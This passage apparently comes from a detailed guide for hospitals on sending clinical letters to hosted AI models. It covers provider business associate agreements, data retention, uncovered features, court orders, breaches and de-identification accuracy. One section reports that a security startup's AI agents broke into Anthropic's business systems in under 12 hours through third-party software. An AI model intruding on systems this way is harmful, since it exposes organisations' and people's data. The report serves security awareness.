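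The researcher has the least sensitive letter but the least freedom to send it to a hosted model. Her university's BAA does not help, because MIMIC's de-identified letters are not PHI and PhysioNet is not a party to the agreement. She could ask PhysioNet about a particular service, or study the provider's retention terms until she is satisfied on each point. Most people in her position will find it quicker to download an open-weight model. If the letter turns out to contain a surname that the de-identification software missed, she must report it to PhysioNet, which would be much more uncomfortable if a provider's 30-day log also held a copy.

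## Deciding whether a provider's contract is enough

The hospital in Ohio may send its heart-failure letter once the company that runs the model signs a business associate agreement (BAA). Most large providers will sign one, but each limits the agreement to particular products, account settings and features. Staff can often open an uncovered feature from the same screen as a covered one. The provider's current pages are the best place to check the limits, because other people's guides go out of date quickly and some were wrong when they were written.

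### The product and the account

A hospital should first check which product its staff will use. OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality* lists six: ChatGPT for Healthcare; ChatGPT Enterprise with a "Regulated Workspace"; ChatGPT for Clinicians, which individual clinicians sign up for; the API with "Modified Retention"; and two versions for US government use. OpenAI offers no BAA for ChatGPT Business, so a small clinic that pays for that plan is not covered.

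A provider's own pages can conflict. According to OpenAI's instructions for obtaining a BAA, ChatGPT Edu, the university version, is eligible if the customer has a sales-managed account, but Edu is missing from the product list. A university hospital with an Edu contract should get written confirmation that a BAA covers Edu before anyone enters patient data.

To get a BAA for the API, a customer emails OpenAI, which reviews each request individually, usually within a few business days. OpenAI does not require an enterprise contract, so a small practice can get a BAA. The BAA normally covers the API only if OpenAI has also applied a special retention setting to the customer's account.

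On Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's plan for large organisations, the BAA takes effect only when the account's "Primary Owner" turns on HIPAA compliance in the settings and accepts the agreement. For the API, the owner must sign the BAA and then ask Anthropic to switch the service on. The agreement covers only the account that accepted it, so a hospital group with a separate account for each site has to check each one. Anthropic covers the main chat features only under versions of the BAA accepted after 2 December 2025, and the API features only under versions accepted after 1 April 2026. A hospital that signed earlier may need to accept the newer text.

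### What the provider keeps

An API has many endpoints, the addresses that a program calls for particular jobs such as generating text or storing a file. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) posted a list of 21 endpoints that customers may use for protected health information (PHI) once their account has one of two settings. Under *zero data retention*, OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers after serving the request. *Modified abuse monitoring* only keeps the text out of the logs that OpenAI searches for misuse, and the API's storage features still work.

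With either setting in place, customers may send PHI to every endpoint on the list "even if data is retained". A "HIPAA-eligible" endpoint can therefore still store patient data. The file-upload and batch endpoints are both eligible, and both keep data until somebody deletes it. OpenAI keeps conversations in the older Assistants feature indefinitely unless the customer deletes them, and then takes 30 days to remove them. A hospital could comply with its BAA and still leave a year of discharge letters on OpenAI's servers. The Conversations endpoint is on neither the January list nor the current one, so patient data should not be sent to it.

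The choice between modified abuse monitoring and zero data retention matters most when a programmer forgets to switch storage off. If the hospital has modified abuse monitoring and sends the letter through the Responses API with storage left on, OpenAI keeps the plain-language version for at least 30 days. Under zero data retention, OpenAI treats storage as off whatever the request contains. A hospital with few developers will usually be better off with zero data retention, even though it loses some features.

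Under every setting, OpenAI still scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its software flags for human review, because American law requires it to report such material. This does not affect the discharge letter, but a children's hospital that wants to send clinical photographs should ask what happens after a false match.

The location of storage and processing also needs checking. OpenAI lets customers choose a storage region, but it runs the model inside the region only for the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. If a London hospital picks the British region, OpenAI stores its data in Britain but may process it elsewhere. Customers outside the United States also need a contract amendment and OpenAI's approval for one of the retention settings, and they pay 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. The regional commitment doesn't cover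 account data, billing data or answer schemas.

OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention or modified abuse monitoring for particular models and customers, after written notice. Depending on the reason, it may then keep the text in encrypted logs that staff read only if the law requires it, or let staff read prompts that its software flags. The BAA would still apply, but the hospital's risk analysis would be out of date. The hospital should have these notices sent to someone who understands the consequences, since they might otherwise go to whoever opened the account.

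Some guides for programmers are wrong about whether providers train on customer data. According to one on The Neural Base, a tutorial site, OpenAI uses its 30-day API logs for abuse detection and "model improvement". OpenAI's terms rule out training on API data unless the customer opts in. A hospital that relied on the guide could refuse the service for a mistaken reason.

### Tools that fall outside the agreement

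Coverage of web search can vary across one company's products. OpenAI's BAA covers search in its eligible ChatGPT workspaces, because the chatbot uses OpenAI's own index and sends no queries to outside engines such as Bing. In the API, the BAA excludes live search and covers only a mode that reads stored pages, and only for projects with zero data retention. An older preview version of the search tool searches the live web despite that restriction, so a programmer who copies an old code sample could send a patient's rare diagnosis out to the web without any warning.

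Other ChatGPT features outside the BAA include "improved memory" (which draws on a user's past chats), internet access for code that the chatbot runs, and tasks triggered by events in connected apps. These are off by default in the eligible products, but an administrator can turn them on for groups of staff. OpenAI says that a feature missing from its list is not automatically covered.

Anthropic's BAA covers web search in both its chat product and its API. It excludes connectors, the links that let Claude read a user's Google Drive or email, because the data then goes to another company. Anthropic also warns that zero data retention may not apply to data that outside websites handle during a search. In API accounts set up for HIPAA, it disables file storage, batch processing and code execution. A hospital that wants to rewrite a year of letters overnight can therefore run the batch job under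 OpenAI's BAA but not under Anthropic's.

Anthropic's tables have separate columns for whether a feature is available and whether the BAA covers it, and many available features are not covered. For example, with the right configuration, the BAA covers Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, in a terminal window, but not its extension for a popular code editor. A hospital programmer who used the extension to debug the letter tool with a real letter would break the hospital's rules, even though the account was properly licensed.

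The practical remedy is for the hospital to write down every feature its tool uses, check each one against the provider's current list, turn off any that aren't on it, and repeat the check when the provider changes the list.

### The newest models

The strongest models often come with different terms. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists the models subject to its 30-day retention rule, so far the Claude Fable models and the restricted Mythos versions. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* describes two types of API account that can handle patient data under the BAA. A "HIPAA-ready" account can use the Fable models, with retention, while an ordinary account with zero data retention cannot use them. One account can't be both, so a hospital that wants Fable for difficult charts and zero retention for everything else needs two accounts and has to make sure staff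 use the right one.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes a risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its logging rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, but called it essential. OpenAI took the opposite position that August, when it announced "Private Safety Processing" in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Under this system, automated tools look for patterns of misuse across a customer's stored requests. The customer keeps the text in its own storage, or holds the encryption keys if OpenAI stores it, and OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert.

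Anthropic then softened its position. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports a similar scheme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's November list still has 30-day retention as the default for all these models. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications until the new scheme reaches them, but Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement.

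Hospitals should welcome both schemes, but the stored requests become another collection of patient data to secure and eventually delete. The schemes also control only what is kept after processing, since the model still has to read the letter unencrypted. A hospital that accepts ordinary retention instead can ask whether it qualifies for customer-managed encryption keys and a log of staff access to the retained text, which Anthropic offers to some organisations.

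### Buying through a cloud company

Many hospitals already have a BAA with Amazon, Microsoft or Google and would prefer to buy the model there. Amazon's Bedrock service has several retention modes, including one that stores nothing and the sharing mode that Claude Fable 5 requires. An administrator can lock the mode for the whole organisation, and any hospital on Bedrock should do this early so that a team can't turn on sharing to try a new model. Amazon's pages conflict on whether text from the Fable models stays with Amazon. Anthropic says it does, but that doesn't resolve the conflict.

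It is unclear whether Anthropic's BAA covers Claude on Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service. Anthropic's main BAA page lists Claude in Foundry as covered, whether Anthropic or Microsoft hosts the model, but a footnote on its page about covered models excludes anything bought through a third-party cloud provider. A hospital should ask both companies which of them is the business associate for its account, and keep the replies. If neither will answer clearly, the hospital should not send patient data to Claude through Foundry.

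### Liability and the customer's own promises

A contract's legal terms get less attention than its features but may cost a hospital more. The November 2024 version of OpenAI's healthcare addendum capped OpenAI's total liability at $1 million or three times what the customer had paid over the previous year, whichever was greater. If a hospital paid $200,000 a year and had sent OpenAI data on 500,000 patients, it could recover at most $1 million after a breach at OpenAI. That is $2 a patient, which might cover little more than the notification letters. The clause puts no such cap on the customer's liability.

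The customer also promises to test the service for accuracy in its own uses, let only suitably qualified people use it for healthcare work, and train its staff on the terms. It agrees to send only the minimum necessary PHI, so a hospital that sends whole charts without thinking can't later blame the provider for taking them. The duty to test accuracy matters in practice. Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24×7* that the patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard of 2026, largely because staff accept answers without enough scrutiny.

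Lawyers should look closely at two other passages. OpenAI promises to report breaches "promptly" but does not specify a number of days, which may not suit a hospital with its own deadlines. The addendum also lets OpenAI use PHI "as otherwise permitted by applicable law" and does not mention de-identification, so a hospital that wants to rule out the reuse of de-identified letters should ask for a sentence prohibiting it. OpenAI has since widened the list of eligible services, and the liability terms may have changed too, so a hospital should read the version it is offered.

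Felix Busch, a radiology researcher in Munich whom Arnett interviewed, would also ask vendors whether the customer can lock the model version, whether the vendor announces updates, and whether the customer can test or reverse a change.

### A court order that stopped deletion

A court order can override a provider's retention period. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve users' conversations indefinitely, including ones it would normally have deleted within 30 days. The order came in copyright litigation brought by the *New York Times* and others, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

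According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order to preserve data affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and API customers without zero data retention. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, and it did not affect API customers with zero data retention because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. The company still holds a limited set of data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team may open, and it no longer has to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

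A later order is easy to confuse with this one. In November 2025 OpenAI was fighting an order to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations, sampled from December 2022 to November 2024. That order did not cover business, Edu or API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Gülen (2025), on the technology site Dataconomy, confused the two and described the sample as the data that OpenAI had to preserve indefinitely.

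For hospitals, the preservation order mostly harmed people who had already broken the rules. A doctor who pasted a letter into a personal account in June 2025 and deleted it that evening may have left a copy that OpenAI still holds. Hospitals that followed OpenAI's addendum were safe, because at that time it allowed PHI in the API only on endpoints that could run without retention. But since January 2026 OpenAI has let BAA customers use endpoints that store files and conversations, so a similar order today could cover patient data from a hospital that had followed its contract.

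A court can also order a hospital to preserve the logs of a local model. The hospital would at least know about the order and could argue its own case.

### An intrusion at Anthropic

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. They got in through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed limited access to its sales, human resources and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The exposed material included meeting notes, pay and job offer details, internal Slack messages, and some customers' contact and account information.

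AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that nobody had reached customers' conversations with Claude, the model's answers, its source code or its model weights. The company had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and closed the access the same day.

According to Anthropic, the prompts were not in the systems that the agents entered, so the separation that matters most to a hospital worked. But a hospital has only Anthropic's word for that. A criminal could also use the type of information that was stolen to pose as the hospital's account manager and ask an administrator to change a setting.

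This was the second such report in a year. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim that someone had gained unauthorised access to a restricted model through the systems of one of its vendors. A hospital should therefore also ask about the provider's suppliers, including which of them can access prompts.

### Why some organisations still refuse

A hospital can read all these documents and still decline, and its most basic reason is that it can't check the provider's promises. It can test whether a feature is off in its own account, but it can't see whether a deletion job ran in the provider's data centre or who opened a log. Auditors' reports help, though they cover past periods and the controls the auditor chose to sample. No contract clause can rule out access to the data under foreign law, which is a bigger concern for European hospitals.

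After a breach at the provider, the hospital normally has to tell its patients, answer the regulator and defend the lawsuits, and can then recover its losses from the provider only up to the cap in the contract. Running a model locally does not remove this liability, but it lets the hospital control the security measures it will have to answer for.

Patient trust is harder to measure. A patient who learns that her letter went to OpenAI may not care that a BAA was in place. A hospital with close ties to a small town, or a clinic that treats addiction or HIV, might reasonably decide that explaining the contract afterwards would be too late. That decision would be a judgement about a particular community rather than evidence that hosted models are insecure.

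The last reason concerns a hospital's own staff. *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (ICT&health, 2026), citing the health news site STAT, reports that Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked access to OpenEvidence after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. OpenEvidence is an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature. Patrick Woodard, the organisation's chief information officer, then faced objections to the restriction.

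Those objections are unsurprising because so many clinicians rely on the tool. The same article cites a JAMA study that counted 271 million queries from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. A third of the physicians' queries concerned treatment and patient management, the questions where doctors are most tempted to add case details. The study did not examine whether the answers were accurate or helped patients.

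OpenEvidence offers individual users a BAA, so a doctor may believe that the tool is allowed. MaineHealth's *Do NOT enter PHI or other sensitive data into OpenEvidence*, a notice that the hospital group's staff must acknowledge before they open the tool, explains that an individual's BAA does not cover sharing MaineHealth's data. MaineHealth had tried to negotiate its own agreement but had not reached acceptable terms. The same confusion is likely over ChatGPT for Clinicians, which also has a BAA for individual users.

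Monument removed the tool, which stops the leak on its own network but does little to stop doctors from using the tool on their phones. MaineHealth left it open behind a warning, which keeps a useful reference available but depends on busy people reading the warning. Neither hospital could rely on an agreement with individual doctors. Only a contract with the institution, or a substitute that staff like as much, could close the gap.

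That contract is now easier to get. Pennic (2026), in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, reported on 4 December that OpenEvidence would offer BAAs to institutions and connect its tool to any electronic record system without licence or integration fees. Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*, suggested that the free offer could set the company apart from its many competitors. OpenEvidence has relied on advertising for income, so hospital lawyers should check what the BAA allows it to do with queries, including de-identified ones.

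### Hospitals that signed

Cedars-Sinai, a large hospital in Los Angeles, has connected OpenEvidence to its patient records. According to HIT Consultant, when a clinician asks a question, the tool reads the open chart and uses the patient's diagnoses, drugs, past procedures and allergies. That is far more of the record than most doctors would type. The hospital can control and log the data sent to the tool, which it could not do with a physician's private account, but it also has to justify how much of the chart the tool reads.

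Other hospitals began with general-purpose models. Stanford Medicine Children's Health built an internal chatbot on Microsoft's cloud with OpenAI's models, and staff had used it about 350,000 times by the time Arnett wrote about it. Boston Children's Hospital built a similar tool, whose users were split about equally among administrators, researchers and clinicians. Both hospitals are now starting to adopt OpenAI's healthcare product. Sarah Lindenauer, who leads innovation strategy at Boston Children's, said a partnership probably makes more sense in the long run than building everything in-house, given the resources required and the pace of change. The hospital has kept its own tool running while it evaluates the new one.

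Sheba Medical Center in Israel announced an agreement with OpenAI in July 2026, the company's first with a hospital outside the United States. PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not train on Sheba's data and that the agreement includes data isolation and audit procedures. Sheba also plans to add its own clinical protocols so that answers reflect how its doctors practise.

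These examples show that well-resourced hospitals with their own lawyers and security staff have judged the contracts acceptable. They are weaker evidence that the contracts are enough for sending patient records. Stanford's chatbot is mainly for non-clinical staff, its most common use was editing text, and 5% of users accounted for half of the conversations. Boston Children's had not yet connected its tool to its record system.

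Evidence of benefit from using language models on patient data is modest so far. Stanford tested a tool from Epic, its record-system vendor, that reads a patient's message and parts of the chart and drafts a reply. In an 11-month study of 61 clinicians, the paediatric staff used the drafts for about 13% of messages and thought they saved 1.2 minutes on each. Their burnout did not change. The study covered a single task and used older models, and current ones would probably do better.

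The strongest argument for signing may be that staff who have no approved tool will use an unapproved one, as Monument discovered. A prompt sent under a BAA with zero data retention is far safer than the same prompt sent from a personal account. Boston Children's presents its internal tool as an approved alternative to public chatbots. A good local service can also keep staff off unapproved tools, but a prohibition alone does not.

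### Whether a cloud company protects records better

Supporters of hosted models also argue that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon has more security engineers than any hospital and fixes flaws faster, so records are safer there. Hospitals do have trouble defending themselves. Ransomware attacks and unverified claims of attacks against American healthcare organisations rose by 64% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to a Comparitech report that Becker's Hospital Review summarised. One quarter's rise, based partly on such claims, is weak evidence of a trend, but a new server for a local model would join networks that are under constant attack.

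Breach data does not show that outside companies are safer. The credit-rating firm Moody's found that, among the healthcare organisations it rates that had suffered a cyber incident since 2020, attackers reached 59% through a third-party vendor, compared with 40% across all sectors (*Health IT news and digital transformation trends*, Becker's Hospital Review). In the largest health data breach in American history, criminals stole data on about 190 million people in 2024 from Change Healthcare, a vendor that processes claims, after logging in through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication.

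But "vendor" covers everything from a ten-person billing firm to Amazon, and the Moody's figure describes how attackers got in, without comparing how often vendors and hospitals are breached. A provider's size is not a reliable guide to its security either. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2025 that a cyberattack on Oracle Health had compromised patient data from LifeBridge, an American hospital group. Oracle runs one of the largest clouds, though the attackers entered older servers that came with a company it had bought. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read senior American officials' email, and a federal review board later concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

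The patient's record stays in the hospital's own system whichever model the hospital uses. A hosted model adds a copy at the provider, and a local model adds a new server and new logs inside the hospital. The hospital should compare those two additions.

Retention largely determines how much patient data a provider holds. If a hospital sends 200 letters a day to a provider with 30-day retention, the provider has about 6,000 letters at any time. With zero data retention, it has almost none beyond those in the machine's memory at that moment. If the hospital's programmers upload the letters as files and never delete them, the provider has 73,000 after a year. A local service also needs a limit on its stored chats and logs, as the one in Bonn did.

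For routine letters, a large provider with zero data retention adds less risk than many vendors that hospitals already use without much thought. A hospital with a weak security team might well increase the risk by running the model on its own server. The case for refusing a hosted model is stronger when the records would do serious harm if exposed, or when the provider insists on keeping copies.

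### When the contract is enough

The table assumes that the hospital has already met the legal conditions for sending the record at all.

| Situation | Is the contract enough? | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors use personal accounts, or accept a BAA as individuals | No | Sign its own BAA or block the tool, and offer staff an approved one |
| Routine letters, with zero data retention and only covered features | Usually | Turn off storage and uncovered tools, and recheck the provider's list regularly |
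| Routine letters, with a new model that requires 30-day retention | Often | Use an account that the BAA covers, and add the retained copies to the risk analysis |
| The tool needs connectors or live web search | Only for the part that the provider covers | Sign an agreement with each outside company, or turn the feature off |
| Psychiatric, addiction or similarly sensitive records, or patients at risk from a foreign government | Often not | Keep these records on a local model, or leave them out |
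| The provider's pages conflict, or it won't say who the business associate is | Not yet | Get a written answer before sending patient data |
| Nobody at the hospital has the job of checking settings and reading notices | Not yet | Assign the job first |

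## Removing or shielding patient details before using outside computers

A hospital that decides its contract gives too little protection can still use outside computers. It can remove details that identify the patient before sending a letter, which is called *de-identification*. Or it can send the whole letter to machines that it controls more closely than an ordinary hosted service, including some designed to prevent their operator from reading their memory. It can also combine the two methods.

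### What American law counts as de-identified

HIPAA no longer restricts a record once it has been properly de-identified, so a hospital could send it to any company without a business associate agreement (BAA). HHS accepts two methods of de-identification.

*Safe Harbor* is a checklist of 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital must remove, whether they belong to the patient or to her relatives, employers or household members. They include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record and insurance numbers, device serial numbers, full-face photographs, and any other unique number or code. The hospital must also remove all parts of a date except the year, and any place smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in the area that shares them. Ages up to 89 may stay, and higher ages become "90 or older". The hospital must also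 have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient. A letter that still called her the former mayor of the state capital would not meet this condition.

Under *Expert Determination*, someone with suitable statistical training must judge that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is "very small", even if the recipient combines the text with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS gives no number for "very small". *Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) cites a threshold of 0.09, about one chance in eleven, from Ontario's privacy commissioner. *PrivMeSA* (2026), a paper on letting a local model consult remote ones, borrows a similar rule from the US Medicare agency, which does not publish counts of fewer than 11 patients. The expert method suits a hospital that needs to keep some dates or places.

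HHS acknowledges that data de-identified by either method still carry some risk of identification, which it calls very small but "not zero".

### Anonymous and pseudonymised data in Europe

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, but it does apply to *pseudonymised* data, in which a hospital has replaced the identifiers with codes and kept the key. Lawyers long disagreed about whether such data are also personal data for a recipient without the key.

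The EU's Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymised data in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the failed bank Banco Popular Español. It passed some of the comments in pseudonymised form to Deloitte, which was valuing the effects of the bank's resolution. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had never told people their comments would go to Deloitte.

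According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient who cannot realistically identify anyone. But the court also held that the duty of the Single Resolution Board (SRB), which had sent pseudonymised comments to Deloitte, to inform people depended on the SRB's own point of view when it collected the comments. The SRB could identify the commenters, so it should have told them about Deloitte. A European hospital likewise has to tell patients who receives their data, even if the recipient could never identify them.

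The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from the EU's data protection regulators, treats data that are personal for a hospital as personal for any company that processes them on the hospital's behalf. Otherwise, a hospital could escape the law by outsourcing. Letters without names can therefore still fall under the GDPR on a vendor's servers. If a hospital instead sends excerpts to an independent research institute that decides for itself how to use them, regulators would judge from the institute's position whether the excerpts are personal data.

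A model provider could therefore get the lighter treatment only if it were free to decide what to do with the letters, which most hospitals strongly want to avoid. So the hospital in Cologne still needs its processor contract, impact assessment and C5 attestation, even if it removes every name.

The draft could still change. The consultation ends on 30 October 2026, and Sidley expects most of the text to survive (*EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). In February, the Council of the EU rejected the European Commission's proposal to write its own reading of the judgment into law (Stalla-Bourdillon, *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, 2026). Until the matter is settled, a hospital should treat pseudonymised letters as personal data. Removing names is still worthwhile because it reduces the harm if a log leaks and supports the hospital's case that it sends no more than necessary.

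### One letter through the pipeline

Suppose the hospital in Ohio wants to remove the identifying details from its heart-failure letter, have a hosted model write the plain-language version, and put the details back. The software that finds the details has to run inside the hospital, because using a hosted model to find them would mean sending out the full letter.

The software first detects identifiers. Fixed patterns catch phone numbers and most dates, and lists catch common names. A trained model uses context to distinguish the name in "Dr Rose" from the verb in "her temperature rose". The record system holds the patient's name, address and hospital number, so the software can search the letter for them directly.

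The software then replaces each identifier with the same substitute throughout. The patient might become PERSON-1 and her daughter PERSON-2. Otherwise, the model could not identify which of them is supposed to weigh the patient every morning. Some systems use realistic false names instead of codes, a technique called hiding in plain sight. If the detector misses a real name, a reader cannot easily distinguish it from the false ones around it. Codes are easier to find in the model's answer and replace with the original details, so they suit this task better, while false names suit a dataset that many people will read.

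Dates need different treatment because the model has to know that the patient stayed for a week and should have a blood test ten days after going home. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (Hellemans, Stroobants and colleagues, 2026) describes tools, developed with Antwerp University Hospital, that shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days. This hides the real dates but keeps the intervals between them. Vaguer dates become ranges, so with a shift of ten days, "May 2023" becomes "May/June 2023".

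Shifted dates can still help identify a patient. Staff in Antwerp wrote 91.4% of 4,770 notes between Monday and Friday, so an attacker with a long record could rule out any shift that put routine notes on Sundays. Hellemans and colleagues recommend a separate shift for each patient or stay, of more than a year in either direction where feasible. Shifting by a multiple of seven days keeps the weekdays right, which helps when a letter mentions a Friday clinic, but it leaves an attacker fewer shifts to try. In the United States, Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the month and day. A shifted date is arguably still derived from the real one, so a hospital that shifts dates has a stronger legal position if it relies on an expert's determination instead.

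The hospital sends the altered letter with an instruction to leave the codes as they are. When the answer comes back, the hospital's software replaces the codes with the real details and reverses the shift in every date, including any new dates the model worked out. A model sometimes drops a code or swaps two people, so the software should hold back any letter with a missing or unknown code, and the doctor still has to read the result.

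The table that links codes to patients stays in the hospital, which can delete it once the letter is finished. HIPAA allows such codes if the hospital does not derive them from information about the patient and does not disclose how to reverse them. Initials or a scrambled hospital number would break that rule.

### Precision, recall and the letters that leak

Researchers score detectors with three measures. *Recall* is the share of real identifiers that the software finds. *Precision* is the share of the items it removes that are real identifiers. *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two, or 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

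For example, if a letter contains 20 identifiers and the software removes 24 items, 19 of them correctly, its recall is 19 out of 20, or 95%. Its precision is 19 out of 24, or 79%, and its F1 is 86%. F1 gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, but a missed name and a deleted drug dose do different harm, so a hospital should ask for both recall and precision.

Accuracy, the share of all words the software handled correctly, is almost useless for judging how well it removes patient details, because most words in a letter are not identifiers. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, tested a modified version of Microsoft's Presidio tool on 2,000 American discharge summaries. The tool was 98% accurate but missed a quarter of the identifying text.

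Even software with high recall will miss identifiers in many letters. If it catches each identifier 99% of the time, and misses are independent, it has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of catching all 20 identifiers in a letter. About 18% of letters would leak at least one identifier, compared with about 2% at 99.9% recall. A hospital that sends 200 letters a day would leak something in about 36 of them at 99% recall and 4 at 99.9%. Real misses tend to cluster, since software that misses an unusual surname once may miss it each time it appears. At the same recall, fewer letters would then leak identifiers, but each of those would leak more.

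Without a business associate agreement (BAA), every name the filter misses is a disclosure that HIPAA does not allow. If the provider has signed a BAA that covers the service, a missed name goes to a company that may lawfully receive it, and an imperfect filter still removes most of the identifiers. Hospitals should be wary of vendors who offer de-identification as a way to avoid signing a BAA.

### How well the detectors work

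*Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, a Bordeaux study by Dorémus, Russon and colleagues, tested detectors of patient details on the short notes that triage nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. The researchers first tried three open-weight models with instructions alone and got no useful results. They then fine-tuned the models on 6,097 notes and tested them on 3,000 others picked at random. Mistral 7B did best, with an F1 of 0.967. Llama 2 7B and Mixtral 8×7B scored about 0.87.

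In that test, 935 notes contained at least one identifier. Mistral removed everything it should have from 93.3% of them, leaving at least one identifier in about 63. Only four notes still contained a name, which was a patient's in one note and a medical staff member's in the other three. These results are good, but the notes were easy because those with identifiers held only about two each. This implies that Mistral caught roughly 97% of identifiers. At that rate, a model would leave at least one identifier in nearly half of discharge letters that contained 20.

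Hellemans and colleagues tested the removal of patient details from longer notes, written in Dutch. They trained one small model on 4,470 annotated notes from Antwerp University Hospital and another entirely on synthetic notes that a language model had written about invented patients. They tested both on 300 other notes from the hospital, which two physician-researchers had annotated independently. They scored the models by characters of identifying text, so removing half of a phone number earned half credit.

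| Detector | Recall on 300 hospital notes | Recall on 100 general-practice notes |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on the hospital's notes | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| Small model trained only on synthetic notes | 96.1% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, a general language model run locally | 84.2% | 60.8% |
| DEDUCE, an older rule-based Dutch tool | 75.9% | 57.2% |

On the hospital's own notes, the hospital-trained model did about as well as the two annotators, who scored 98.8% and 98.5%. The annotators had also helped decide the correct answers, so this doesn't show that the model matches a physician. The model removed only 0.24% of the text it should have kept.

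The synthetic-trained model did better than the hospital-trained one on notes from a general practice, reversing their earlier order. A model trained at one hospital also learns how that hospital writes names and dates, and it does worse when the format changes. When the team changed how patient names appeared in a set of synthetic notes, the hospital-trained model's recall fell by 19 points. The synthetic-trained model lost at most 4.6 points in any of these tests, so a hospital without annotated notes can start from a synthetic-trained model and lose little. But 90% is still far from safe for the general-practice notes, which held about 40 identifiers each. Only one physician annotated those notes, so some of the drop may come from the annotation.

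Other evidence also shows that trained detectors can work poorly on unfamiliar notes. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) reports that a trained detector found only 39% of the names in nursing notes that were new to it, while dictionary tools found 97%. Small general-purpose models are a poor choice as detectors, as the Lausanne hospital study also found, though Hellemans and colleagues gave Qwen only light instructions and a larger model would probably do better. Qwen was also slow, taking more than three hours to process the 300 hospital notes. The hospital-trained model took 18 seconds on the same graphics processor and just over five minutes without one, so a hospital could run it on a server it already owns.

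Published recall may be too high for all of these systems, because researchers measure it against identifiers that people marked by hand. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the people had missed. A hospital should have two people mark up a few hundred of its own letters, from several departments, and test the detector on those before relying on it.

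### Medical details lost along the way

Detectors also remove medical information by mistake, because Parkinson is a surname as well as a disease and a laboratory value can look like a hospital number.

Aghakasiri and colleagues had a computer scientist and a physician review 500 wrong removals from each of several detectors and decide whether each loss changed anything clinically relevant. In 204 referral letters to rheumatologists, 89 of the 500 wrong removals by Llama 3.3, a large open-weight model, changed something clinically relevant. On the American discharge summaries, the figure ranged from 252 for Llama to 444 for a tool called Deidentify. Physicians rated most of the relevant losses as high severity.

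Llama made about 2,400 wrong removals in the rheumatology letters, or 12 per letter, and 18% of those removals mattered clinically. An average letter therefore lost about two clinically relevant details. That loss is tolerable for counting diagnoses across a thousand letters but much more worrying for a summary that a doctor will act on.

In the pipeline for the heart-failure letter, the damage is partly reversible because the software puts back whatever it took out. If it mistakes a drug's name for a surname, the name returns in the final version, but the model never received it and so could not explain what the drug is for. In a research dataset, nobody restores the original, so the detail is lost. Hellemans and colleagues give the example of a two-month-old baby whose age becomes "0 years", which a paediatrician could not work with. Their software therefore keeps more precise ages for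 young children.

### Identifying a patient from a clean letter

Even if the detector works perfectly, the letter still describes a particular person, and a language model can find clues to that person's identity that no checklist covers.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested what a model could still infer about patients after identifiers were removed from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with Philter, a widely used rule-based tool, and trained a small language model to guess the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. The model guessed sex correctly more than 99.7% of the time and did better than chance on everything else. Its guesses about the borough were nearly as good as those of a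 model that read the original notes.

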